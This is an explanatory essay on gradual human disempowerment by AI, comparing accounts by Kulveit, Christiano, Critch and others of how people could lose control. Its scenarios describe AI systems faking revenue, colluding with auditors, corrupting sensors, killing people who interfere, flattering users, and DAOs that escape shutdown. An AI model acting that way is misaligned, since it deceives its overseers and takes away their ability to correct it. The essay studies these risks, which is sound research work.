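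AI could reduce a state's need for its citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated and productive. Soldiers sent against a crowd may refuse to act, perhaps because they have relatives in it. Automated forces would remove that risk for rulers, and AI surveillance could stop many protests before they began. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI to understand their own rights.

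Governments would have strong reasons to adopt these systems. A country that relied on human soldiers and planners might fall behind its rivals. AI administrators would work around the clock, and rulers would like officials who don't take bribes or build factions. At first the public might be pleased too, because crime would fall and services would improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing ones meant. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that short attention spans would make this worse. Governments would rush to rescue industries in visible trouble, while nobody dealt with the slow decline of people's role in the economy.

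The best real-world evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. A ruler with enough oil money can pay the army and keep powerful families loyal without asking the public for anything. Citizens who pay little tax have less to bargain with and less reason to take part in politics.

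*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to governments that would depend on taxes from AI. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens generally have good public services and a comfortable standard of living but can't vote their rulers out, which makes these two countries better examples of relative disempowerment.

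Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens. But Norway still needs its people to work, and most of them pay taxes. Oil has never replaced a country's whole workforce, so none of these cases shows what would happen if AI did.

### How the three systems weaken each other

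Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people expect to keep these systems in check can also spread harm. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. The pressure to adopt AI also affects all three systems at once, so perhaps none will be able to correct the others.

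Even a successful fix in one part of society can move the problem to another. Suppose most workers in a country lose their wages, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. Households can afford to live again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. It could threaten to cut off protesters' payments without losing any revenue.

Citizens might demand a referendum before any change to the payments. Then their income would depend on whatever persuades voters, and AI companies might control the most persuasive media. Citizens could ask for strict rules on AI propaganda, but the government would write and enforce those rules, which would give it more power over what people read.

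A milder version of this has happened in Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and residents who had counted on the money could do little about it that year. But Alaskans could still vote, and the dividend has been a major issue in state elections ever since. Moving a burden to the state makes people more dependent on it, but the state won't necessarily fail them.

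Kulveit uses the term "shell game" for the habit of answering a concern about one system by pointing to another. When he explains that automation could destroy people's economic power, he often hears that the state will redistribute the wealth. When he explains why governments might lose interest in their citizens, he hears that democratic culture will protect them. Each answer is reasonable, but it relies on a system that is also becoming less dependent on people. Kulveit finds this habit especially common among specialists, who know one system well and assume that the others will keep working.

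He also describes "flinches", in which intelligent people follow the argument and then change the subject to a more familiar risk or to a detail, such as whether machines will ever give better massages. Some alignment researchers tell him that future aligned AI will either solve the problem or be unable to save us. Kulveit replies that powerful companies and governments will build that AI, and that by then weaker AI will already have changed what those institutions want. He thinks AI companies have little incentive to dwell on such questions. As an example, he cites an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses cures for diseases in detail but says very little about how to organise an economy that no longer needs human work.

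Kulveit presents this as a personal account, and it can explain only why people might overlook a good argument. People would naturally react the same way if the argument were too vague to engage with, and one of its most careful readers complained that it was.

### The three-properties objection

In a comment on the original post about the paper, this reader accepted that society's alignment probably relies on human labour and thought, but expected AI to concentrate power in the hands of a few people rather than take it away from everyone. The reader based this on three properties of the world that they thought would probably last. Developers who want to can stop AI from telling outrageous lies or tampering with measurements. No powerful society will give highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they share human values. No country will find itself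 in a conflict where a war that could destroy humanity looks like a good idea.

The reader was not very sure of the first property, and put the chance of AI systems that scheme against people at perhaps 20%. But if all three hold, company owners will still be people who know what their AI systems are doing and can change it. The reader asked how these owners would lose their money, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everybody was starving.

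One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the three properties fully broke down. Companies can do plenty of damage through manipulation without outright lies. AI systems might never get legal rights, but competition would still push people to let them make decisions, and the co-author expected this safeguard to weaken first. The argument did not depend on war, although fear of war could create bad incentives.

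The co-author also doubted that owners today know what their property is doing, and admitted that they had little idea what companies were doing with their own investments. Even an owner who notices a problem may be unable to fix it, because a company that stops a harmful practice can lose business to rivals that continue. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a similar trap, in which a board overrules its AI's advice and the share price plunges because the AI had a far better strategy.

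The reader answered that companies generally do serve their shareholders, even if the shareholders barely understand them. This is a serious problem for the thesis. In the invented economy above, labour's share falls to 5%, and the rest goes to whoever owns the machines. If the owners are people who can spend the money as they like, workers have lost their influence but humanity as a whole hasn't. That could still be a terrible outcome, but the remedy would be to spread ownership more widely. There is a separate dispute, about misaligned agents, over whether AI systems that faithfully served individual people would prevent even this outcome.

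*Why do we need social singularity?* predicts conflict between a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and fortunes depend on AI, and people who have lost their work or their autonomy. Such resistance could also interrupt gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make it ineffective. Their argument holds only for the later stages, because people will still make up most armies and police forces when the first big job losses come.

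Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer to the same paper's point about differences between countries. If cautious countries gave up some of the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies might end up being those whose people had the least influence.

### Would owning capital protect people?

Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that living off capital after wages disappear would not keep people in power. Millidge compares such owners to European aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the land and controlled politics. The aristocrats were well placed to stay dominant because the new factories and railways needed huge investments, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence.

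Millidge's first explanation is that the landowners owned farmland, while the highest returns came from factories and mines. Diversifying wouldn't have solved this, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners also couldn't tell how much a site was worth to a factory owner, so they charged too little rent and missed out on some of the new wealth.

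Millidge argues that even a small leak shrinks the original owners' share a little more with every round of growth. As an invented example, suppose people own everything at first and the economy doubles ten times, growing to 1,024 times its original size. If AI systems capture 1% of the new wealth that human-owned capital produces in each doubling, people still own about 95% at the end. If AI systems capture half, people own less than 6%, although they are 58 times richer than at the start. Millidge guesses that existing owners probably receive less than half of the value in today's economy, but doesn't measure it.

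A bigger problem with the comparison is that the aristocrats lost their wealth to other people, whereas humanity would have to lose its share to AI systems that can own property and keep what they earn. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build such independent agents, though they might arise through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. The proposed remedy is to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control.

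Millidge's last reason doesn't require AI to own anything. Shareholders usually have much less control over a company than its managers, who understand it better and care more about it. If AI systems ran companies, people might remain the legal owners long after losing the power to direct those companies. This is the best reply to the question about shareholders in the three-properties objection, but it is incomplete, because shareholders with little control can usually still collect dividends and spend them as they wish.

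Millidge is less gloomy about living standards than Kulveit and colleagues. Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than they do now while their share of the economy fell towards zero over many decades or even centuries. Whether people survived after that would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed and whether those systems wanted the same resources as people. A reader of Millidge's essay objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with a common interest, and suggested that a peaceful transfer of power to AI might be no more troubling than one to our children. 80,000 Hours also allows that people might one day willingly hand the future to AI systems they consider worthy successors, but worries that they could hand it over by accident and that the successors might not be conscious.

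Even if capital does protect its owners, most people don't own much of it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste, where the powerful have less reason to care about anyone else. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, notes that the capital of the rich tends to grow faster because they save more and earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Concentrated ownership matters most when capital produces a large share of all income, as it would if AI replaced labour.

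### Four families of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues first propose measuring how much influence people are losing. Statistics agencies could report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI makes. In culture, they could count how much popular content people still create. In politics, they could use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them. These measures are all proxies, so Christiano's warning applies. For example, a company could keep its official count of AI decisions low by having a manager sign each one without reading it.

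Other remedies would limit AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI ownership of assets, and governments could tax AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation in important work. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have more reason to evade them as AI became more valuable, and because the limits would need wide international support.

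*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments pass a tax of this kind before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that depended on the tax for revenue would start to resemble the rentier states the paper warns about. If citizens owned part of the AI companies directly, the money could reach them without passing through the treasury, though this would still depend on the state respecting their property.

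The third group of remedies would strengthen people's influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic processes. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would represent a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems in negotiations. They warn that giving people more direct power isn't enough by itself, because a direct democracy might be especially vulnerable to harmful changes in culture.

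The last family is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human values. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that there is not yet a compelling picture of what success would look like. In a later online discussion, Duvenaud called the subject "much less shovel-ready" than work on AI systems that behave well until they can safely betray people.

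## Whether the catastrophe needs misaligned AI agents

If every AI system did what its user wanted, Christiano's whimper wouldn't happen, because it follows from a failure of intent alignment. Critch thinks his own stories could still come true, because companies with loyal software would still have to compete. Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". Duvenaud argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

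Kasirzadeh's account depends least on misaligned agents. In her MISTER scenario, much of the harm comes from AI that does what its users want, such as propaganda tools that persuade voters and surveillance systems that find dissidents. An intent-aligned tool would also help the criminals who attack power grids. The hospital systems that fail in the crisis may not be misaligned either.

The dispute between Christiano and Critch is harder to settle, because they describe nearly the same events and disagree about what causes them.

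### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

In the discussion under Critch's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the production web was ordinary misalignment, since the software clearly wasn't serving the companies' owners. Critch asked how anyone could tell. A terrible outcome doesn't prove misalignment, because systems loyal to different users can still produce a result that all the users hate.

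Christiano then asked where an aligned company would act against its shareholders. It would automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they do. Competition forces it to do all this but doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. An aligned steelmaker, for example, could build robots as fast as its rivals and then spend the profits on whatever its shareholders wanted. If drinking water ran short, its AI would work as hard to find water for them as it does to find iron ore. If the whole industry were heading for disaster, the AI chief executive could explain the problem to the board.

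Critch answered that the board would have given up its regular meetings with the AI chief executive. At first, the board uses these meetings to correct decisions it dislikes. But they slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can stop alone without putting its company at a disadvantage. Critch calls their failure to agree to stop together a bargaining failure.

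Christiano replied that such an AI is plainly misaligned. Alignment research is supposed to prevent an AI from keeping the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. An aligned executive would keep in mind that its shareholders want to stay alive, even without constant supervision.

Critch and Christiano partly meant different things by "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating a nearly aligned system as fully aligned. A system that gets 9,999 out of 10,000 decisions right has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he still thought the companies in Critch's scenario were nowhere near aligned with their shareholders. Critch's arithmetic also matters only if a single mistake is fatal. An executive that makes a hundred mistakes in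 a million decisions and tries to correct them is much safer than one that hides them.

Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the meetings take. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, and a law requiring every company to hold the meetings could solve the problem. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, the AI was badly misaligned all along, and such a law would be a poor substitute for fixing the misalignment.

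### How hard does competition push?

Christiano also doubted that competition could ruin people who still owned things. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and you save only 95% because you spend more on living well. By his estimate, your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, but you would still be about 5,000 times richer than at the start. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost much less than that, so companies would gain very little by ignoring human needs.

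Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but thought ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them starts to care only about efficiency. The change is too subtle for leaders to notice and regulate, but it makes that culture more productive, so the other has to develop a similar subculture to keep up. The small advantages add up until people who don't mind the loss of human control hold most of the power, and then they lose control too.

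Christiano asked why people who only want power would beat people who want a good life but also invest for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence would be to copy or invest in the ruthless companies, which could work together well because they all want the same thing. Christiano pointed out that those companies are competitors, so an American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to a Chinese rival would lose business even if both valued production. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices. That is possible, but companies that cared about people could make the same deal, so it doesn't explain why the ruthless ones would win.

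Christiano's estimate has a weakness too, because it takes property rights for granted. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (Ngo, 2026) argues that people who reason mainly in economic terms overlook autonomy, roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn hostile. Ngo lists Christiano and Shulman among the influential thinkers who often apply economic ideas to advanced AI. He thinks political power depends largely on what would happen in the worst case. Free trade made America richer, for instance, but even most of its military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. A shareholder who is 5,000 times richer but gets all their food from automated companies would be similarly dependent.

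Ngo also credits economic thinkers with some very good predictions, including that AI would spread through society and attract huge investment. Dependence is dangerous only if somebody might exploit it, so if every AI is loyal to its user, the danger comes from other users.

### The same events with a different culprit

In April 2021, Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish "Another (outer) alignment failure story", which he had written a few months earlier. In the story, AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons in ways that people can't follow, so people judge the systems by results, such as whether their bank balances go up and their cities survive simulated wars.

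In some early failures, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from it report that everything is fine. People respond sensibly by penalising AI systems for frauds that come to light later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. This works for years, because the systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as a problem. But the machines also build and maintain the cameras. In the end, they break into the sensors, replace the data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

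Competition matters as much in this story as in the production web. People are frightened and at first could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. But when Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. Each one looks for a plan that people will approve of in hindsight, and finds one. None of them is trying to help people and failing because of what the others do.

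The two stories differ most clearly in how their AI systems handle warnings. In Christiano's story, AI watchdogs frighten or reassure people depending on what people ask for, and eventually nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. He explained that an aligned watchdog would tell people how somebody could corrupt the sensors and recommend ways to prevent it. In Critch's story, an AI chief executive gives its board an honest warning, and the board overrules it.

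Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought the two stories were quite similar. One presents the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination and the other as a failure of intent alignment. Shah argued that both failures make the stories much more plausible, and that fixing or greatly reducing either one would leave neither story very plausible. Critch agreed. Shah's best guess was that technical researchers could do more good by working on intent alignment, but that a researcher's own interest in a topic mattered more.

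Christiano's view is partly compatible with this. He listed several things that could have prevented the ending he described, including aligned systems, deals made in advance and a competent world government. He also thinks AI causes or worsens many existential risks besides misalignment, although he believes intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web. If Shah is right, it makes little sense to argue about which failure is the real cause, and it would be more useful to ask which one people are more likely to fix in time.

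### Is gradual disempowerment a separate danger?

Tom Davidson, who had earlier studied the principal-agent problem with Carlier, took up the same dispute in August 2025 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025). He argues that the most convincing versions of the thesis either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. He doesn't consider gradual disempowerment an important separate risk, though he thinks it is a useful way to look at those two risks.

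Like the reader who raised the three-properties objection, Davidson argues that people will still own capital when wages disappear, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that their pay might fall to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax whatever they earned. The result could be extreme inequality, but Davidson sees no reason why the people at the top would lose power too. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them before they lose everything, and they have strong selfish reasons to listen. Davidson accepts that all of humanity could lose power even with aligned AI, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

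Kulveit replied that it depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that the AI solves every problem of AI safety, a catastrophe would of course need misalignment. But if it means that the AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks people could still lose power. He compared the owners of capital to the British monarch. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the thirteenth century, but the king now has little say in how the government spends it.

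A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave in more peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to these two. On this view, the monarchy is a better example of a violent takeover followed by some sensible surrenders.

Kulveit's point about governments is stronger. He asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up just approving its decisions, with no person really in charge. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people.

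They also disagreed about who would control culture. Davidson expects people with money to keep control because they decide what to buy. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He cited anonymous accounts that influence political debate in the United States and are run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money. Davidson replied that people would still own the AI systems that produced the culture. But as another of the paper's co-authors noted, the owners might be shareholders in companies that compete to produce the most addictive content. The AI could be perfectly aligned with those companies and still be bad for everyone who reads its output.

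Davidson did find one version of the thesis distinctive. In it, AI systems quietly pursue their own aims when nobody can check, but don't try to take over. About twenty companies sell them, and anyone who wants to compete has to use one, even if it passes on less than 1% of the value it creates. People who benefit come to believe that nothing is wrong. Davidson thinks this scenario is coherent but doubts that it would last, because companies could have millions of AI researchers work on alignment, all thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. These researchers would probably solve alignment if they were fairly well aligned themselves, but if they were badly aligned they might sabotage the work, which would be a case of the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

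One of the co-authors replied that his main worry was that aligned systems may perform much worse than misaligned ones. Even if somebody finds a way to align AI, competition may then keep companies from using the aligned systems.

People could know how to build aligned AI without every AI being aligned, just as engineers had designed good seat belts decades before most drivers wore them. If gradual disempowerment happens because companies reject safe but expensive AI, the catastrophe involves misaligned agents, as Davidson says, but those agents are in charge because of competition. A new alignment technique would then help only if it were cheap enough or if the law required it.

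### Would corrigible AI be enough?

Some alignment researchers hope to build corrigible AI, which accepts correction and acts as an extension of its user. In an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, one of them argued that corrigible AI would solve the whole problem. The researcher compared using it to having artificial legs, and using an independent agent to having servants carry you around in a chair. People with artificial legs still decide where to go, so on this view they haven't lost any power.

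The researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed but pointed out that the paper takes a different view. A co-author confirmed this, saying that even perfectly aligned personal representatives might not solve collective problems in people's favour. He wasn't certain, and his view depended mainly on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together. If several small states were in an arms race, their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might rush to make threats they couldn't take back, while the states with weaker diplomats refused any complicated deal for fear of a trick.

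His other example was about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who honestly defend their interests. But other people in the city don't care about monkeys, so they can spend all their time getting rich, and they gradually become much more powerful than the representatives. Companies bid enormous sums for the forest, and the government taxes it heavily. Eventually, even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

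This is a good illustration of how loyal representatives could fail, but it doesn't show that disempowerment could happen if every AI were loyal. The monkeys lose because many of the people in the city don't work for any monkey.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. In the model, several AI systems each give some of their resources to people and grow in proportion to what they keep. If even one system with resources is below a certain level of alignment, the human share eventually drops to a low level. Competition between AI systems helps people only while those systems need human cooperation, and after that the number of systems makes no difference.

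But "eventually" could be a very long time. Suppose generous AI systems own 99% of all resources and a selfish one owns 1%. Every system doubles its resources each year, but the generous ones then give a tenth of theirs to people. The selfish system overtakes the others after 44 years, by which time it has grown about 18-trillion-fold. People would have plenty of time to notice and tax it. If the selfish system started with half the resources, it would be ahead after one year.

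A person can also have full control of an AI and still feel unable to use that control. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 research summary by a scholar whose mentors included Kulveit and Duvenaud, argues that people could lose power for good even if they could shut their AI systems down. A company that can switch off its AI may never dare to, because it would quickly lose customers to its rivals.

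Experiments with today's models provide only weak evidence on this question. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes studies in which AI agents that could communicate privately pursued conflicting goals and did worse as a group, although nobody had told them to collude. But the paper notes that none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The results suggest that safety training for individual models doesn't guarantee a well-behaved group, but they can't show how a group of perfectly aligned agents would behave.

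### Three cases

"Every AI does what its user wants" could describe several different worlds. In one, AI advisers warn people of danger and people act on the warnings. In another, people believe the warnings but are caught in a race that none of them can quit on their own. In a third, the AI is loyal to a few owners and everyone else lives with the results. The table shows whether each catastrophe could still happen in these worlds.

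| | People heed the warnings | Users are caught in a race | AI serves a few owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's whimper | No | No | No |
| Critch's production web | No | Yes | Only if the owners accept extinction |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse | Less likely | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Only if people choose it | Yes, if people can't regain control later | Yes, for everyone but the owners |

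Loyal AI prevents the whimper in all three worlds, though Christiano could still expect other disasters there.

If people heeded the warnings, boards and governments would learn about the production web in time to stop it. They might hand many decisions to AI, but Davidson thinks that could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would be less likely because engineers would repair weak power grids before anyone attacked them. Some danger would remain, since the attackers would have good advisers too.

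This case depends heavily on users choosing good advice. One of the paper's co-authors asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Davidson himself describes a world in which alignment is solved but companies sell AI that flatters its customers, because customers don't like unwelcome truths. In a sense, such an AI is doing its job, since it gives customers the flattery they want.

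A race is much more dangerous, but Davidson thinks the leading powers could escape it because they will face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If they chose only once, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. But if they choose every year, a country that starts racing gains an extra 2 that year and loses 2 in every later year, because the other country stops holding back. Racing is then worthwhile only if a country cares less than half as much about each year as about the year before.

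The agreement fails if a single year's lead is enough to win for good, since the other country couldn't punish the cheating later. It also fails if neither country can tell whether the other is cheating. Davidson describes how this could happen with AI. Before a country's AI could trust a rival's AI, it would have to inspect all of the rival AI's code and training data, but the rival won't allow that because the inspector might pass on the rival's secrets.

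In the discussion under Critch's post, Shulman was optimistic about such agreements. He argued that a few powers control much of the world economy and even more of the AI industry, so only a few governments would have to agree. These governments have avoided nuclear war so far, and superintelligent advisers would tell their leaders that an uncontrolled race would kill them too. Shulman granted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought it unlikely. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to human extinction this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%.

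Another participant described a version of Critch's flash war in which nobody knowingly takes a great risk. Each country's AI honestly believes that threatening automatic retaliation is the safest strategy and persuades its leaders of this, but both AIs are wrong. Shulman answered that an AI good enough to control nuclear weapons should predict such a disaster. The participant was less sure that leaders could tell whether an AI was good enough, since governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. This war supports Critch's argument better than the production web does, because loyal but incompetent systems could start it.

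Gradual disempowerment requires people to lose power permanently, which is harder to explain if their AI is loyal. Davidson suggests that people could wait out a ferocious race in a bunker and afterwards take control of whatever their loyal AI had won for them. For the loss to be permanent, the race would have to kill them, destroy something they couldn't replace, or push them into using AI that wasn't loyal. Kasirzadeh's collapse could happen however loyal the AI is, because companies in a race may neglect the backup systems that society needs after a shock.

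If AI serves only a few owners, most people can lose their jobs, political influence and safety even if every machine works as intended. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows this on a small scale by simulating an AI assistant that helps one user on a grid. The assistant sometimes left a bystander with less influence over events, even though it had no harmful intent. The effect varied greatly with the assistant's goal, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. A better goal might protect bystanders, but a company would have to care enough about them to choose it.

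Corrigible AI wouldn't help the bystanders, because it would do what its owners want. Davidson finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing as a description of this case. The owners could let markets and competition take power from everyone else, without needing a coup. The surveillance and inequality in Kasirzadeh's scenario would also fit this world. The production web would be less likely to end in extinction, because the owners need food and oxygen too, unless they are among the successionists Critch worries about.

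Under Greaves's definition, it could be an existential catastrophe if the owners survive and everyone else loses power for good. The definition depends on how much of the future's expected value is lost, and a world that serves one man and his friends forever could lose nearly all of it. One reader argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a billionaire killed almost everyone except his supporters, provided that his AI still obeyed him. Another reader found this disgusting, but the loss of expected value is a better reason to reject the argument.

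## How fast the decline runs and when it becomes irreversible

People with loyal AI could still lose everything if they recognised the danger too late. It's hard to say how long they would have, because the accounts describe declines of very different speeds and some give no dates. Even if we knew how long the decline would last, we wouldn't know how much time people had to stop it, because they might lose the ability to reverse it early on or keep it until the last day.

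### How slow is "slow"?

Christiano's whimper spreads through companies and governments because they adopt AI widely before anyone loses control. In *What failure looks like*, he says that such early adoption is less likely the faster AI improves. If progress is fast enough, AI could become dangerous before many police departments have bought it. Christiano thinks the same basic problems would then occur inside an AI laboratory. For example, a laboratory that lets AI systems design their successors might judge each one by how many safety tests it passes. If the successors learned to pass the tests without being safe, the managers would be misled, like the mayor who sees only reported crimes. The process might take months, and the public might never hear of it.

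*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" means gradual compared with a sudden takeover, and that the process might take only a few years. Kulveit and colleagues don't say how long it would take. They argue that people could lose control without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, though a jump could speed up the process. They also note that societies have changed radically within a few years, with governments seizing property and revoking rights.

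Kasirzadeh draws her zigzag decline on a graph whose time axis has no units, because she considers the timing uncertain. As a rough guide, society in her MISTER scenario weakens for more than a decade, from the late 2020s, when companies start deploying AI rapidly, until the collapse in 2040. The blackouts, market crash and riots of the collapse follow one another quickly, so someone who saw only the last few weeks might take it for a decisive catastrophe.

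### The production web at high speed

In the slower versions of Critch's production web, most of the companies replace their workers "within a few years", and the later stages have no dates, but the fast version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* has a timetable. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so it releases free software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are roughly businesses run by software. The DAOs look for profitable deals, arrange them by email and keep a share of the profits.

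| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart releases the currency and the software |
| Day 30 | Five DAOs are running; by day 60 there are dozens |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can predict human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably |
| Days 90–100 | News sites secretly run by DAOs leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them |
| Day 150 | DAOs do business with almost every major company |
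| By month 6 | Work begins on well-defended factories and other facilities |
| Months 6–12 | One DAO builds free homes, up to 100,000 a day, and robotic farms |
| Start of year 2 | A DAO brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some leaders to encourage them |
| The following months | Three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and people realise too late that they can't stop them |
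| No date | Resources such as farmland, water and oxygen run out, and people die |

People therefore lose the ability to stop the web within about two years, and extinction comes at some unspecified time after that.

Time is short, and although a few officials worry, governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing good. People are delighted with their free homes, and homeowners who might have complained about falling house prices receive cars and yachts. The news is full of praise for the DAOs, and some religious leaders call them a miracle.

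Critch takes no position on how fast this could happen, and some of the steps look much too quick. Getting land and building permits can take longer than the story's first year. In the final stage, each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more every day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become 60 million in ten days. In practice, mining and transport would slow this growth.

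If every step took ten times as long, the same events would fill about twenty years. Critch would call it the same process, but people would have much better chances to interrupt it. Voters would have several elections between the first DAOs and the first self-building factories, and journalists would have years to find out who owned the news sites. Competitive pressure might still keep the process going despite the greater opposition, but a process that is robust at high speed may not be if it runs this slowly.

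### Critch's forecast

In October 2024, Critch published *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the post that introduced industrial dehumanization. He estimated a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would survive that stage but gradually hand the Earth over to AGI and then die out, which left a 15% chance of survival. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

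Critch said in the discussion that extinction could become inevitable well before it was complete. His forecast therefore allows for a period, perhaps ten years long, in which people are still alive but can no longer save themselves.

The two risks don't overlap, so the 50% is a share of all possible futures. By Critch's estimates, people survive the first AGI systems in 65% of futures, and gradual extinction follows in about 77% of those (50 out of 65). He thought humanity would probably die out even if it avoided the early loss of control that most of his colleagues were working to prevent.

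This is one person's estimate from 2024, and its dates depend on his expectation that AGI would probably arrive before the end of 2029. He based that partly on more than a decade of private forecasting practice, which he didn't think he could convey briefly in a blog post. His reasons for expecting gradual extinction, such as successionism, explain why the risk might be high but not why it should be 50% rather than 20%. He didn't regard the outcome as fixed and asked readers to help change it. Kulveit and colleagues quote his forecast in their paper but don't make their own.

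### Passing the limit without noticing

In the whimper, people may never agree that anything has gone wrong. In the production web, they eventually become certain that something has gone wrong, but by then the machines' facilities are too entrenched to shut down. In gradual disempowerment, people may know about the problem and complain, but governments and companies no longer need them and so have little reason to respond.

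Nobody has to notice the point of no return for it to exist. In a toy model with invented numbers, people lose 10% of their remaining influence every year, and they can reverse the decline only while they still have at least 30% of what they started with:

influence after t years = 100% × 0.9ᵗ

People's influence falls to the 30% limit after 11.4 years, with no visible sign that the decline has become irreversible. They lose ten percentage points of influence in the first year but only about three in the twelfth, so they lose their last chance to reverse the decline in the year with the smallest loss so far. If they instead lose 50% of their remaining influence every year, they pass the limit after only 1.7 years.

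They would also have to act well before then. Suppose it takes five years to agree on a reform and carry it out. In the slower case, people would have to start no later than 6.4 years into the decline, when they still had about half their influence and might not feel any urgency. In the faster case, they would have to start more than three years before the decline began.

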